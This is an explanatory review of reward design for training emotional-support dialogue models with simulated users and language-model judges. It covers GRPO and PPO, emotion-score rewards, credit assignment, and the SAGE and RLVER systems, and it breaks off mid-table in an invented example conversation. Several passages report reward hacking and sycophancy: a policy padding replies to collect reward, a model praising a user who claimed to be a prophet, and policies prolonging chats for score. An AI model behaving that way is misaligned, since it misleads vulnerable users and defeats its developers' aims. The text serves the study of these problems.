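# Reward design for empathetic dialogue models trained with simulated users or language-model judges

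## Training a conversational model with rewards

A dialogue model is a language model that converses with people. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train one to comfort people in distress. The model produces replies, a grader scores each reply or conversation, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have taken the score from a second language model, which either plays the distressed person or grades the replies from outside the conversation.

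Before a conversational model can be trained with rewards, someone has to decide how to turn its replies into numbers, and that decision largely determines what the model learns. Suppose a user writes that a colleague presented her work as his own, and that she shouted at him in front of the team. One reply comforts her by saying that anyone would be furious. Another advises her to see the manager tomorrow and bring the dated drafts. A third gently disagrees with her and suggests that she owes the team an apology for shouting. Which reply should earn the highest reward may depend on who judges them and when. The user may prefer the comfort on the evening she writes and the disagreement a month later, while a counsellor might want to hear more before giving any of the three.

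### Empathy and emotional support

Psychologists divide empathy into two parts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines cognitive empathy as the ability to identify what another person is feeling, and affective empathy as the ability to respond in a way that fits the feeling. People can have one without the other, as when someone notices distress but offers nothing, or responds warmly without understanding what happened. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also separates empathy from emotional contagion, the more basic tendency to catch another person's mood without recognizing where it came from.

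A reward acts only on a model's text, so reward designers need a definition of empathy as it appears in writing and can leave aside whether the model feels anything. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) provides one, developed with clinical psychologists for online peer support. The definition has three parts: emotional reactions such as warmth or concern, interpretations that convey an understanding of the person's experience, and explorations that ask about feelings the person has not stated. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, turned a similar idea into a fixed sequence of steps. Their model summarises what the user wants and feels, reasons about the situation, names the emotion, and then replies. In this research, empathy therefore means recognising a feeling, understanding its cause and expressing that understanding.

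Emotional support conversation is the task in which a supporter uses such skills to ease a seeker's distress. *FiSMiness* (2025) lists work crises and interpersonal conflicts as typical causes, so the quarrel above is a standard case. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) defined the task and divided it into exploration, comforting and action. It includes all three stages because advice given before the supporter understands the problem may be irrelevant, and so offensive or even harmful, while comfort with no prompt towards change may leave the seeker feeling no better. The framework has no stage for disagreement, so the third reply has no obvious place in it.

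### Why imitation was not enough

The older way to teach these skills was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded replies word by word. In *Before and After ChatGPT*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024 and found that the earlier work relied mostly on specialised models for narrow tasks, with explicit mechanisms for empathy. Recorded conversations were scarce. Crowd workers playing seeker and supporter produced ESConv, the best-known collection. By Yuan and colleagues' count, it has only about 900 training conversations, averaging 14.5 turns. EmpatheticDialogues has more than 19,500, but they average about two turns. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) list the resulting problems as too little data, rigid dialogue structures and weak generalisation to new situations.

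More data would not solve every problem, because a recording contains only one reply to each message and doesn't show what the seeker would have said to a different one. Fine-tuning also treats every recorded reply as equally worth copying, whether a crowd worker's reply is dull or inspired. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, writes several training methods as one formula, in which each example has a weight of exactly 1 in supervised fine-tuning but a weight that depends on the reward in reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues accept that fine-tuning teaches style, but find it limited for teaching reasoning that adapts to the user. They still use it as a first stage before reinforcement learning.

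### One step of reinforcement learning

The model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation for text as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word.

An episode is one complete attempt at the task. In the usual training of chat models from human preferences, an episode is a single prompt and a single answer. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. In emotional support, however, the user's next message depends on the policy's reply. If the policy tells a user who is upset about a colleague to see her manager, she may object that the manager is the colleague's friend,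 and the policy must respond to that objection. Multi-turn episodes can be run with a simulated user, which is a language model that plays a person with a written persona, situation and goal. The simulated user describes its problem, the policy samples a reply, and the two take turns until they reach the goal, the conversation fails or they hit a turn limit. The episode then receives its reward, often a single number for the whole conversation.

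In the last step, the training program calculates the advantage by subtracting the reward expected in that situation from the actual reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the episode's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting the expected reward makes learning much less noisy without changing its average direction. However, it does not identify which sentences earned the reward, so if all the tokens share one advantage, a tactless second turn in a conversation that ended well becomes more probable along with everything else.

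Left alone, this procedure can carry the policy far from the competent model it started as. Lambert describes runs that ended in nonsense, repeated text or sudden changes of language. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for distance, and the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL term holds the policy near its starting point, so a smaller β lets the policy change more to increase reward.

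In practice, the program estimates the divergence from text the policy has just produced, subtracting the logarithm of the starting model's probability for that text from the logarithm of the policy's. If the starting model gave a reply probability 0.01 and the policy now gives it 0.10, the difference is about 2.3, and with β at 0.04 the penalty is about 0.09. For a soothing reply whose probability rose from 0.30 to 0.90, the penalty is only about 0.04. Because the penalty measures distance from the starting model and not the quality of the reply, it offers little protection against a bad habit that the starting model already had.

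### PPO and GRPO

Most of these updates use one of two algorithms. Wang and colleagues tried both when they trained a model on the feelings a simulated user reported. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. The advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. PPO also limits the size of each step. It tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled the episode, and stops pushing that ratio once it has moved a set amount in the desired direction. With the limit at 0.2, PPO stops using a batch to raise the probability of a token from a successful conversation once that token has become 20 per cent more likely.

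Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the limit on step size and drops the second network. The policy instead makes several attempts from the same starting point, and their average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of each attempt is

(reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

If four dialogues that begin with the same complaint about the colleague receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean reward is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

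| Dialogue | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

Training makes D more likely and the other three less likely, with the strongest push against A. B and C may have been decent conversations, but D's higher reward put them below the group average. In a weaker group, the same reward of 0.4 would have counted in their favour. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The table divides the squared differences by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 and lowers D's advantage to 1.44.

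Dividing by the standard deviation also lets a grader's slight preference move the policy as much as a strong one. If the four dialogues had scored 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.58, their advantages would not have changed. This becomes important once a model starts to exploit its grader. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the standard deviation, so that these closely spaced scores would produce advantages of only −0.03 to +0.05. The variant gives a weaker signal from hard cases in which only one of many attempts succeeds. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

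Yang and colleagues attribute the popularity of GRPO and its relatives to their lower computing requirements. A language model can restart from the same prompt repeatedly, so averaging over attempts is easy, whereas PPO's second network is typically a full-sized language model that doubles the memory required. The saving is less clear for dialogue. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, but in dialogue each attempt is a whole conversation, and the other party has to produce its turns too.

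### Where the reward comes from

A program can score an answer in mathematics by comparing it with the known solution, but a reply about a quarrel at work has no such reference, so its reward has to come from some form of judgement.

People can supply the reward directly, by rating replies or choosing between them, or developers can train a reward model on such choices and use it in place of the people. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies in each pair. Because only the gap matters, a single score such as 0.7 has no fixed meaning. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, while a generative one first writes a critique and derives its verdict from that.

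A judge is a language model that grades a reply or a dialogue by following written instructions, often with no special training. A simulated user takes part in the conversation and can report how it feels during it. The two can disagree about the same text. For example, a judge with a counselling rubric might mark down a reply that only soothes an angry employee, while a simulated employee who wanted soothing gives it the top score.

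Developers use language-model judges and simulated users partly because they cost less than people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one piece of feedback from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A modest run with eight dialogues for each of 1,000 scenarios needs 8,000 grades, which at those rates would cost between $8,000 and $80,000 from people and under $80 from a language model. Both figures are probably low, since a long conversation takes more reading than a single answer, but the ratio between them matters more to the choice. Waiting for human grades would also delay training. PPO and GRPO learn from text that the current policy has just written, so human graders would have to be on hand throughout the run.

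AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, but its errors are different. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel over thousands of grades, but a policy trained on biased grades will move in the direction of the bias. Yang and colleagues name two known biases in language-model judges, towards replies in a certain position and towards long replies. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to bring back human feedback.

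Rewarding a stand-in for what developers want can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward in ways that do not serve, or even damage, the intended goal. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the program kept circling a small area to collect the same bonus items and never finished the race.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. It is also a form of reward hacking when the grader scores agreement higher. Lambert notes that preference data can lead to such scoring by favoring support and confidence over accuracy. He gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

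## What an emotion reward measures, and over what span

An emotion reward can measure the reply, the user's reaction, or the user's later benefit. A reward on the reply scores whether the text expresses empathy, for example by naming the user's feeling. A reward on the reaction scores whether the user feels better after reading it. A reward on later benefit would score whether the user is better off a week later.

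A reply that scores well on one of these targets often scores poorly on another. For example, the policy might tell the employee whose colleague presented her work as his own that she must have felt humiliated, and ask what hurt most. This reply is warm, interprets her experience and explores it, so it meets all three parts of the peer-support definition of expressed empathy. But if she has already told several friends and wants only a draft email to her manager, another question about her feelings will annoy her. Telling her that she was right to shout would lift her mood at once, but she might then see no reason to apologise and lose the team's goodwill by next week. The policy could also tell her only that formal complaints close on Friday and that dated drafts count as evidence. That reply expresses no empathy, but she may benefit from it more than from any of the others.

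The targets also differ in what it takes to measure them. The text of a reply is always available, but measuring a reaction requires a real or simulated user, and measuring later benefit requires asking the user again afterward.

### Early emotion rewards

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, took users' reactions as their main target and measured them in real people. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and model reply. From these logs they calculated how positive the user's words were, whether the mood moved from negative to positive, how long the conversation lasted, how much the user typed, and how often the user laughed, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the model for staying close in meaning to the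 user's message and for asking questions. The total reward combined all these signals, each with its own coefficient, and the policy maximised

average reward ÷ c − KL(policy ‖ pre-trained model).

A larger c holds the policy closer to the pre-trained model, as a larger β does in the objective described earlier.

The policy learned only from the stored conversations. Afterwards, 90 crowd workers talked to the models and rated their quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, each on a seven-point scale. Some models had learned from only one signal, so the ratings allow a rough comparison of the signals.

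| Signal rewarded | Empathy rating | Sum of the five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive user sentiment | 3.23 | 15.40 |
| Asking questions | 2.60 | 14.71 |
| Words typed by the user | 2.55 | 13.70 |
| Shift from negative to positive | 2.84 | 13.60 |
| Conversation length | 2.48 | 13.57 |
| Users' up and down votes | 2.42 | 13.00 |
| User laughter | 3.20 | 12.98 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 2.52 | 12.43 |

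Sentiment ranked first, but the summed scores have margins of error of about 1.4 to 1.8 points either way, so even the ranges for the top and bottom rows overlap slightly. Votes did badly because users seldom cast them.

The same experiments produced an early case of reward hacking. One model trained without the KL term learned to ask a question in every turn and fill the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Models trained with the KL term wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. They drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pre-trained model did, but users did not rate their quality higher. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their reward signals did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

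The next system took the reply as its target. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, built PARTNER, a model that edits what volunteers write on the peer-support platform TalkLife. PARTNER inserts or replaces whole sentences and learns when to stop. In the paper's example, a seeker cannot cope with part of their bipolar disorder and a volunteer tells them to relax. The improved version first acknowledges that being manic is scary. The reward was

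1.0 × change in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity.

The change in empathy is the score of the edited reply minus the score of the original, and does not measure any change in the seeker's mood. The scores come from a classifier, about 80 per cent accurate, that rates emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations from 0 to 2 each and adds the ratings. Fluency is roughly the average probability that a general language model assigns to each word. This is small, about 0.14 for PARTNER's output, and the weight of 10 brings it up to the size of the empathy term. The specificity term rewards replies that are easy to match to the seeker's post, because a policy that maximised empathy alone could add "I understand how you feel" to every reply.

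PARTNER raised the empathy score by 1.64 points on average, compared with 1.21 for the best competing model, and it was the only model that did not make highly empathic replies worse. Since the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test score, this result mainly shows that PARTNER learned to score well on that classifier. The human evaluation is better evidence: people with training in therapy compared the edited replies and preferred PARTNER's for empathy, specificity and fluency. Neither the reward nor these tests measured how the person seeking support felt after reading the replies.

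Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, wanted to return to the reaction. Their model, SUPPORTER, was to start with empathy and gradually draw the seeker towards a more positive mood. One part of the reward, at turn T of a conversation of up to ten turns, was

Σ cos(π/2 × t/10) × (positivity of the reply − positivity of the user's message t), for t = 1 to T.

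An emotion classifier with 66 per cent accuracy measured positivity. If a reply is 0.4 more positive than each message the user has sent, it earns 0.40 at the first turn and 1.74 at the fifth, because the sum has more terms. The incentive to be upbeat therefore grows as the conversation goes on, as Zhou and colleagues intended. Another part of the reward was

cos(π/2 × T/10) × cos(π/2 × |positivity of the reply − positivity of the user's next message|).

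The formula was meant to bring the mood of the reply and the user's next message closer together towards the end of the conversation. As printed, it does nearly the opposite. Its leading factor falls from 0.99 at the first turn to zero at the tenth, so the match counts most at the start and not at all by the end.

A larger problem is that neither formula measures how SUPPORTER's own reply affected anyone. The next message came from a recorded conversation in the ESConv collection, where the seeker was answering a human supporter. The formulas therefore mostly measure how cheerful the reply sounds. An older model, MoEL, scored 0.658 on the first formula, second to SUPPORTER's 0.743, and Zhou and colleagues found that this was partly because it repeated lines such as "I am glad I could help you". In a more persuasive test, three crowd workers played seekers in 100 situations and found SUPPORTER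 more supportive than a fine-tuned rival in 59 per cent of comparisons and less supportive in 34 per cent.

Language models that read the whole conversation have since replaced these small classifiers. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) bases its reward on a language model's prediction of how the seeker would rate their negative emotion after a dialogue, from 1 to 5. The model's prompt contains ten finished dialogues with the seekers' own ratings from before and after. In 2025 Wang and colleagues had a simulated user report its own feelings, which also removed SUPPORTER's difficulty with recorded messages. They stated that no existing work had used reinforcement learning to refine large language models for empathic reasoning. This is true only in a narrow sense, because PARTNER had adapted GPT-2 for a similar purpose four years earlier.

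Other work still rewards the reply itself. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trains a reward model on preference data and uses it to score each counsellor reply given the conversation so far.

### Final values, changes and levels

When a user or a judge reports an emotion score after every turn, developers have to decide how to convert the series of scores into a reward. Let e₀ be the user's emotion level at the start, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let e_t be the level after turn t. The reward could be the final level, the sum of the changes from turn to turn, or the sum of the levels. The table compares these three options for three conversations that all start at 30.

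| Conversation | Emotion after each turn | Final value | Sum of changes | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40, 50, 60 | 60 | 30 | 150 |
| Dipping | 20, 40, 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Prolonged | 40, 50, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 30 | 270 |

The changes add up to the same total because the values in the middle cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. The levels don't cancel, so the two extra turns in the prolonged conversation add 120 points even though nothing improves. A policy trained on the sum of the levels could learn to keep a contented user talking, for instance by ending every reply with another question.

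Taking the average level reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The averages are 50, 40 and 54, so the prolonged conversation still scores highest. The incentive can also reverse if the developer measures distress as 100 minus the emotion and subtracts it at every turn. The totals become −150, −180 and −230, and a conversation that broke off after one turn at an emotion of 40 would score higher than all of them, at −60. Rewarding a sum of levels can thus lengthen or shorten conversations, depending on where the scale's zero is. Moving the zero doesn't affect a sum of changes, and it shifts every final value by the same amount.

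The final value and the sum of changes can rank conversations differently. A user who goes from 70 to 75 has a higher final value than one who goes from 20 to 60, but a much smaller gain. The choice doesn't matter in GRPO when every attempt in a group starts with the same user at the same score, because subtracting the group's mean removes the starting point. If the training program compares conversations across different users, final values will favour responses to users who were already nearly content, unless the program also predicts how well each case should go.

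Neither measure distinguishes the steady conversation from the dipping one, and it is debatable whether a measure should. In the example Zhou and colleagues use to explain their task, the seeker's mood sinks over the first two turns before it recovers, and a good question can be painful to answer. On the other hand, a policy that learns from final values is not penalized for causing needless distress along the way, so a developer who wants to discourage it has to add a separate penalty.

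### Which turn earned the reward

A final emotion value, like any single score for a whole conversation, gives every reply the same credit. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual practice in emotional support, including in the work of Wang and colleagues.

Changes can go to individual turns. In the dipping conversation they are −10, +20 and +20. Using each change as the credit for its own turn would discourage the opening reply, even if it asked the painful question that made the later progress possible. The usual remedy is to credit each reply with its own change plus the changes that follow, giving less weight to the more distant ones:

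return at turn t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at turn t, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the total discounted reward for the opening reply is −10 + 19 + 18.05, or about 27.1, in the dipping conversation and about 28.5 in the steady one. With γ at 0.5, the totals are 5 and 17.5, and with γ at 0, they are −10 and 10. The lower the discount factor, the more training favours immediate relief.

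Discounting also affects dialogue length, because the policy gains by reaching a given final value sooner. With γ at 0.95, a final value of 60 contributes 54.2 to the opening reply's return if it arrives at the third turn and 48.9 if it arrives at the fifth. SUPPORTER's discount factor of 0.99, however, applies to two internal steps in composing a single reply, not to turns.

Zhang and colleagues built their method on changes. A judge tracks how much cognitive, affective and proactive empathy the simulated user still needs, and the program treats the three numbers as a point in space:

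distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

reward at turn t = distance before the reply − distance after it.

For example, a user with needs of 6, 8 and 0 is at a distance of 10 from having every need met. A comforting reply that lowers the 8 to 2.5 reduces the distance to 6.5 and earns 3.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the distance itself, which is a level, but this did worse on all three of their benchmarks. They attribute this to the level mostly reflecting earlier turns. If the reward were the level on the 0-to-100 scale, a clumsy reply that takes a happy user from 70 to 65 would earn 65, while a skilful one that takes a miserable user from 20 to 40 would earn 40.

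Crediting each reply individually is difficult for methods like GRPO, which compare several attempts from the same starting point. Conversations diverge after the first reply, so by turn five each simulated user has heard different things. Restarting from every point is impractical, because four replies at each of 15 turns would produce more than a billion conversations. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation instead. They compare the return at each turn with the returns at the same turn in the group's other conversations, compare each immediate change with all the immediate changes in the group, and average the two results.

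The comparison with GRPO is informative because both methods used the same changes, but GRPO used their sum over the conversation while MICA assigned credit turn by turn. On EMPA, a benchmark in which one language model plays a distressed user and another grades the supporter's progress, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.7 before training, 28.2 with GRPO and 58.2 with MICA. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.9, 73.6 and 84.2. However, Zhang and colleagues had adapted their training environment from EMPA, and the gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. On EmoBench, a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding, the smaller model improved from 51.5 to 54.2 per cent. Grading every turn is also slow, taking the judge about half an hour per training step for the smaller models.

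As Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to returns and less to immediate changes, the average test conversation grew from about 27 turns to 32. Both failed and successful conversations got longer. Summing changes gives no reward for idle turns, but while the user still has unmet needs, another turn is another chance to gain reward.

### Simulating later turns to score the present reply

A policy can also learn from conversations that have not happened yet. Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, call their version RLFF-ESC. It starts from a real conversation that stops at some point and has a language model write four possible next replies. For each of them, the same model continues as the supporter, a second model plays the seeker, and a judge rates after every turn whether the seeker feels better or worse,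 from −1 for "significantly worse" to 1 for "significantly better". The simulation stops when the rating passes a threshold or the conversation reaches its turn limit. The original reply then receives

(final rating + 1 ÷ number of turns) ÷ 2.

A reply that leads to a rating of 0.8 after two turns receives a reward of 0.65, while one that leads to the maximum rating of 1.0 after eight turns receives 0.56. The formula rewards a quick improvement more than a slower, more complete one. For the employee, that could favour reassurance over a longer conversation about what she wants to do.

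Running these simulations throughout training would take a lot of compute, so Yang, Chen and Wang run them beforehand. They convert each score to a yes or no and train a small reward model to predict the answer from the conversation and the reply. GRPO then uses the prediction as its reward, plus a smaller reward for following the required format. However, each label depends on a single simulated continuation, which may have gone well or badly by chance, and in which the supporter is the model as it was before training. A reply that opens a difficult subject may look like a mistake if the untrained model handles the subject badly, even if the trained model would have managed it.

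With a limit of eight turns, RLFF-ESC resolved 41.5 per cent of test conversations drawn from ESConv, compared with 26.5 per cent for the same 7-billion-parameter model without this training and 30.8 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o. On ExTES, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT, it led the next-best method by only about two points. Replacing the trained reward model with an untrained one lowered the ESConv figure to 18.5 per cent, so the gain depended on what the reward model had learned. GPT-4o played both the seeker and the judge in these tests. Many conversations ended exactly at the threshold for success, and counting them as successes raised the rates considerably.

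Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred RLFF-ESC's replies to those of the next-best method, in 74 per cent of comparisons. However, the annotators were reading about other people's troubles, and Yang, Chen and Wang acknowledge that they did not measure any change in real users' emotions.

The stated target is "enduring emotional impact", but the reward measures nothing after the conversation ends. The judge is also asked whether the seeker's issue has been solved, yet every permitted answer describes how the seeker feels. For example, an employee could feel significantly better after eight turns while a colleague still had the credit for her work.

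### Comfort now and benefit later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. They define this as how much a conversation supports a person's life over the following days, weeks or longer. Signs include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs, and psychologists already have questionnaires for several of these. Momentary feelings can mislead in both directions, since an athlete may later be glad of painful training and a smoker may despise a habit they enjoy. People also get used to small improvements in mood, so a series of them may not make their lives happier.

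Comfort and later benefit often coincide. For someone whose father has just died, feeling less alone tonight may be most of what any reply can achieve. An emotion reward causes trouble when the comforting reply and the useful one differ, because the score after the conversation looks the same as when they coincide.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the preference for comfort partly to business, since companies earn money from use and retention, and partly to credit assignment. Later outcomes are rare and noisy, whereas approval is available after every reply, so training optimises for approval. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, for example, a benefit that appears 100 turns later carries about 0.6 per cent of its full weight. A factor of 1 would keep all of it, but a person who answered a questionnaire after 20 conversations of ten replies each would supply only one number for 200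 replies. GRPO has an additional problem because it compares outcomes from the same starting point, and a person cannot live the same month four times. A simulated user could report how it feels a month later, but it would have to make up what happened during that month.

Anderson and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that present systems fall short. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but that their well-being did not improve. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic models made users more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the good of others. The first study suggests that the advice didn't help, which is a weaker criticism than saying it did harm. The second does indicate harm, but it counts against emotion rewards only to the extent that they make models sycophantic, for instance by teaching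 them to endorse users who are at fault. Anderson and colleagues also cite press accounts of people who lost sleep and withdrew from others during weeks of intense use. These accounts show that this can happen, but not how often it does or how much the model contributed.

One objection to rewarding later benefit is that it is paternalistic. Someone has to decide that the employee would be better off apologising, and she may have good reasons not to. Anderson and colleagues agree that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. They would let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and require it to justify its disagreement and accept being overruled. This respects the user's judgement, but a person who is upset late at night may well pick the assistant that simply agrees, and an optional mode doesn't help people who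 never select it.

Follow-up questionnaires would be more useful for testing than for training. Developers could randomly assign users to two versions of a model, one trained with an emotion reward and one without, and ask everyone the same questions a month later. The trial would show whether the people who felt better at the end of their conversations were still better off, but it would not identify which replies helped.

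## Using a simulated user's emotion score as the reward

A simulated user can report its mood after every reply, which provides the score needed for training as soon as the conversation ends. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a simulated user, SAGE, to test existing chat models. Wang and colleagues, a largely overlapping team at Tencent, then used the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation as the training reward in RLVER.

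### Writing the character

SAGE prompts a language model to act as a screenwriter, who first creates a persona. The program draws three personality keywords, an age and three sentences the character might say to a friend, and the model infers the rest, including a name, an occupation, hobbies and a way of speaking. In the prompt's example, a few lines about exercise and the trait of impatience become Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old singing teacher who works out, gives up on the classics and gets angry at anything that delays solving a problem. For emotional support, Zhang and colleagues added keywords such as "anger", "suspicion" and "anxiety".

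The language model then writes a background from the persona, an event and a hidden intention. The background describes what caused the event, what the character thought and felt at each stage, who is in conflict with whom, and which remedies have already failed. Every character has the same stated goal of having a heart-to-heart talk and getting emotional satisfaction from it, but the hidden intention is one of eight, ranging from getting practical advice to hearing that one did nothing wrong. The character may hint at this intention but must not reveal it. The employee whose colleague presented her work as his own might want a listener to understand how she feels, not merely comfort her.

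Before the conversation begins, the screenwriter also describes how the character talks in a good, middling or bad mood, which kinds of reply suit the hidden intention and raise the mood, and which kinds lower it. Each simulated user therefore has its own scoring rules, which are the same for every policy that talks to it. The drawback is that a language model sets the character's tastes before seeing any reply. A real person who came only to complain may still welcome an excellent suggestion, but a character whose background lists advice as a cause of irritation is unlikely to.

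### From a reply to a change in mood

SAGE runs two chains of reasoning after each reply. The first infers what the reply was meant to express, whether it suits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. This chain ends with a number from −10 to +10, which the program adds to the current emotion score. The second chain uses the analysis and the new score to choose an attitude, aim and tone, then writes the character's next message.

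The score also determines which of five moods the second chain has to portray.

| Emotion score | Mood in the prompt | What the character does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest | Thanks the model, says goodbye and ends the conversation |
| 70 to 99 | High | Responds fairly positively |
| 40 to 69 | Medium | Has no positive or negative feelings |
| 10 to 39 | Low | Responds fairly negatively |
| Below 10 | Most negative | Says goodbye and ends the conversation |

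The policy never receives the emotion score during the conversation, so it has to infer the simulated user's mood from what the user writes.

Zhang and colleagues show how four chat models answered the same opening message, in which a lonely collector says that lively events leave a sense of something missing. The collector's emotion score started at 40. GPT-4o suggested that the collector might be searching for a deeper connection and asked which piece was missing, which raised the score to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four kinds of "gap" with exercises for filling them, which raised it to 45. DeepSeek-R1 recommended paying attention to exciting moments, and the score fell to 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own data, and the score fell to 30. The collector replied that the analogy sounded impressive but did not address the loneliness of coming home to an empty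 house.

The character in this example starts with an emotion score of 40, the lowest in the medium band. This is the clearest evidence of the starting score, since SAGE's formal description includes an initial score for each character but doesn't specify its value. The diagram that introduces RLVER is consistent with a start at 40, as it labels a conversation with values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

The score starts at 40 and can change by at most 10 points per reply, so a policy needs at least six replies to reach 100. Driving the character away takes at least four, because three of the worst possible replies leave the score at exactly 10, which is still in the low band. The limit prevents one odd judgement by the language model from deciding the result, but it also keeps the penalty for a single terrible reply small. If a policy gave dangerous advice at the end of a pleasant conversation, the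 score could fall only from 90 to 80, and it would rise if the character liked the advice.

### Mood mixed with participation

SAGE's prompt defines "emotion" as a combination of feeling and participation, representing whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". The score therefore partly measures engagement.

Engagement and relief often rise together, but not always. The employee might become absorbed in a conversation that makes her steadily angrier with her colleague, and under the prompt's definition her absorption would count towards a higher score. She might also feel much calmer after two replies and want to stop talking and go to bed, in which case her loss of interest would count towards a lower one. Because the language model outputs a single change for both, we can't tell from a score of 70 how much reflects feeling and how much participation.

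RLVER's instructions similarly tell the policy that it is chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood "or make your relationship with them closer". The developer of a companion app may want this, but a developer who cares mainly about relief could have the simulated user report feeling and participation as separate numbers and use only the feeling score as the reward.

### RLVER's reward and training

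The reward in RLVER is the final emotion score on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = e_T ÷ 100,

where T is the last turn. A conversation that ends at 78 earns 0.78. Wang and colleagues call this a verifiable emotion reward, although it rests on a language model's judgement of each reply. One passage in their method also sets a reward at each turn equal to the current score. That would reward levels, but their account of the experiments uses only the final score, as the reward for the whole dialogue.

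The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, simulated the users. Training used 500 scenarios and testing used another 100, with both sets covering all eight hidden intentions. Each time a scenario was used in training, PPO ran one conversation and GRPO ran four. With a batch size of 32, a PPO run of 350 steps would contain 11,200 conversations, or about 22 for each training scenario. Two further terms in the objective encouraged varied replies and made the policy imitate its own high-scoring conversations.

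Wang and colleagues give the maximum conversation length as ten turns in their main text but eight in the appendix. The shorter limit makes the task harder, because raising the emotion score from 40 to 100 takes an average gain of 7.5 points per reply over eight turns, compared with 6 over ten.

Some models were trained with a "think-then-say" template, which requires the policy to reason about its strategy in a marked block before writing the reply. A format reward gives zero to output that breaks the template, however well the user responded. The template is meant to make the policy consider what the user feels and how they might react to a reply.

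The other template is for replying immediately, without thinking first. Unlike the thinking template, it includes guidance that friendly replies are usually brief and casual and that interjections are welcome. Comparing the two templates therefore tests the combined effect of thinking and a different style instruction. The style difference could matter a great deal, since a short reply has less room to show that the policy understood a complicated story.

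### One conversation, turn by turn

The following invented conversation applies these rules to the employee. Her hidden intention is to have someone understand her feelings in depth. Her emotion score starts at 40, and the conversation can last up to eight turns.

| Turn | The policy's reply | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says that it is sorry and that things will get better | −4 | 36 |
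| 2 | Asks what went through her mind when the colleague began to speak | +6 | 42 |
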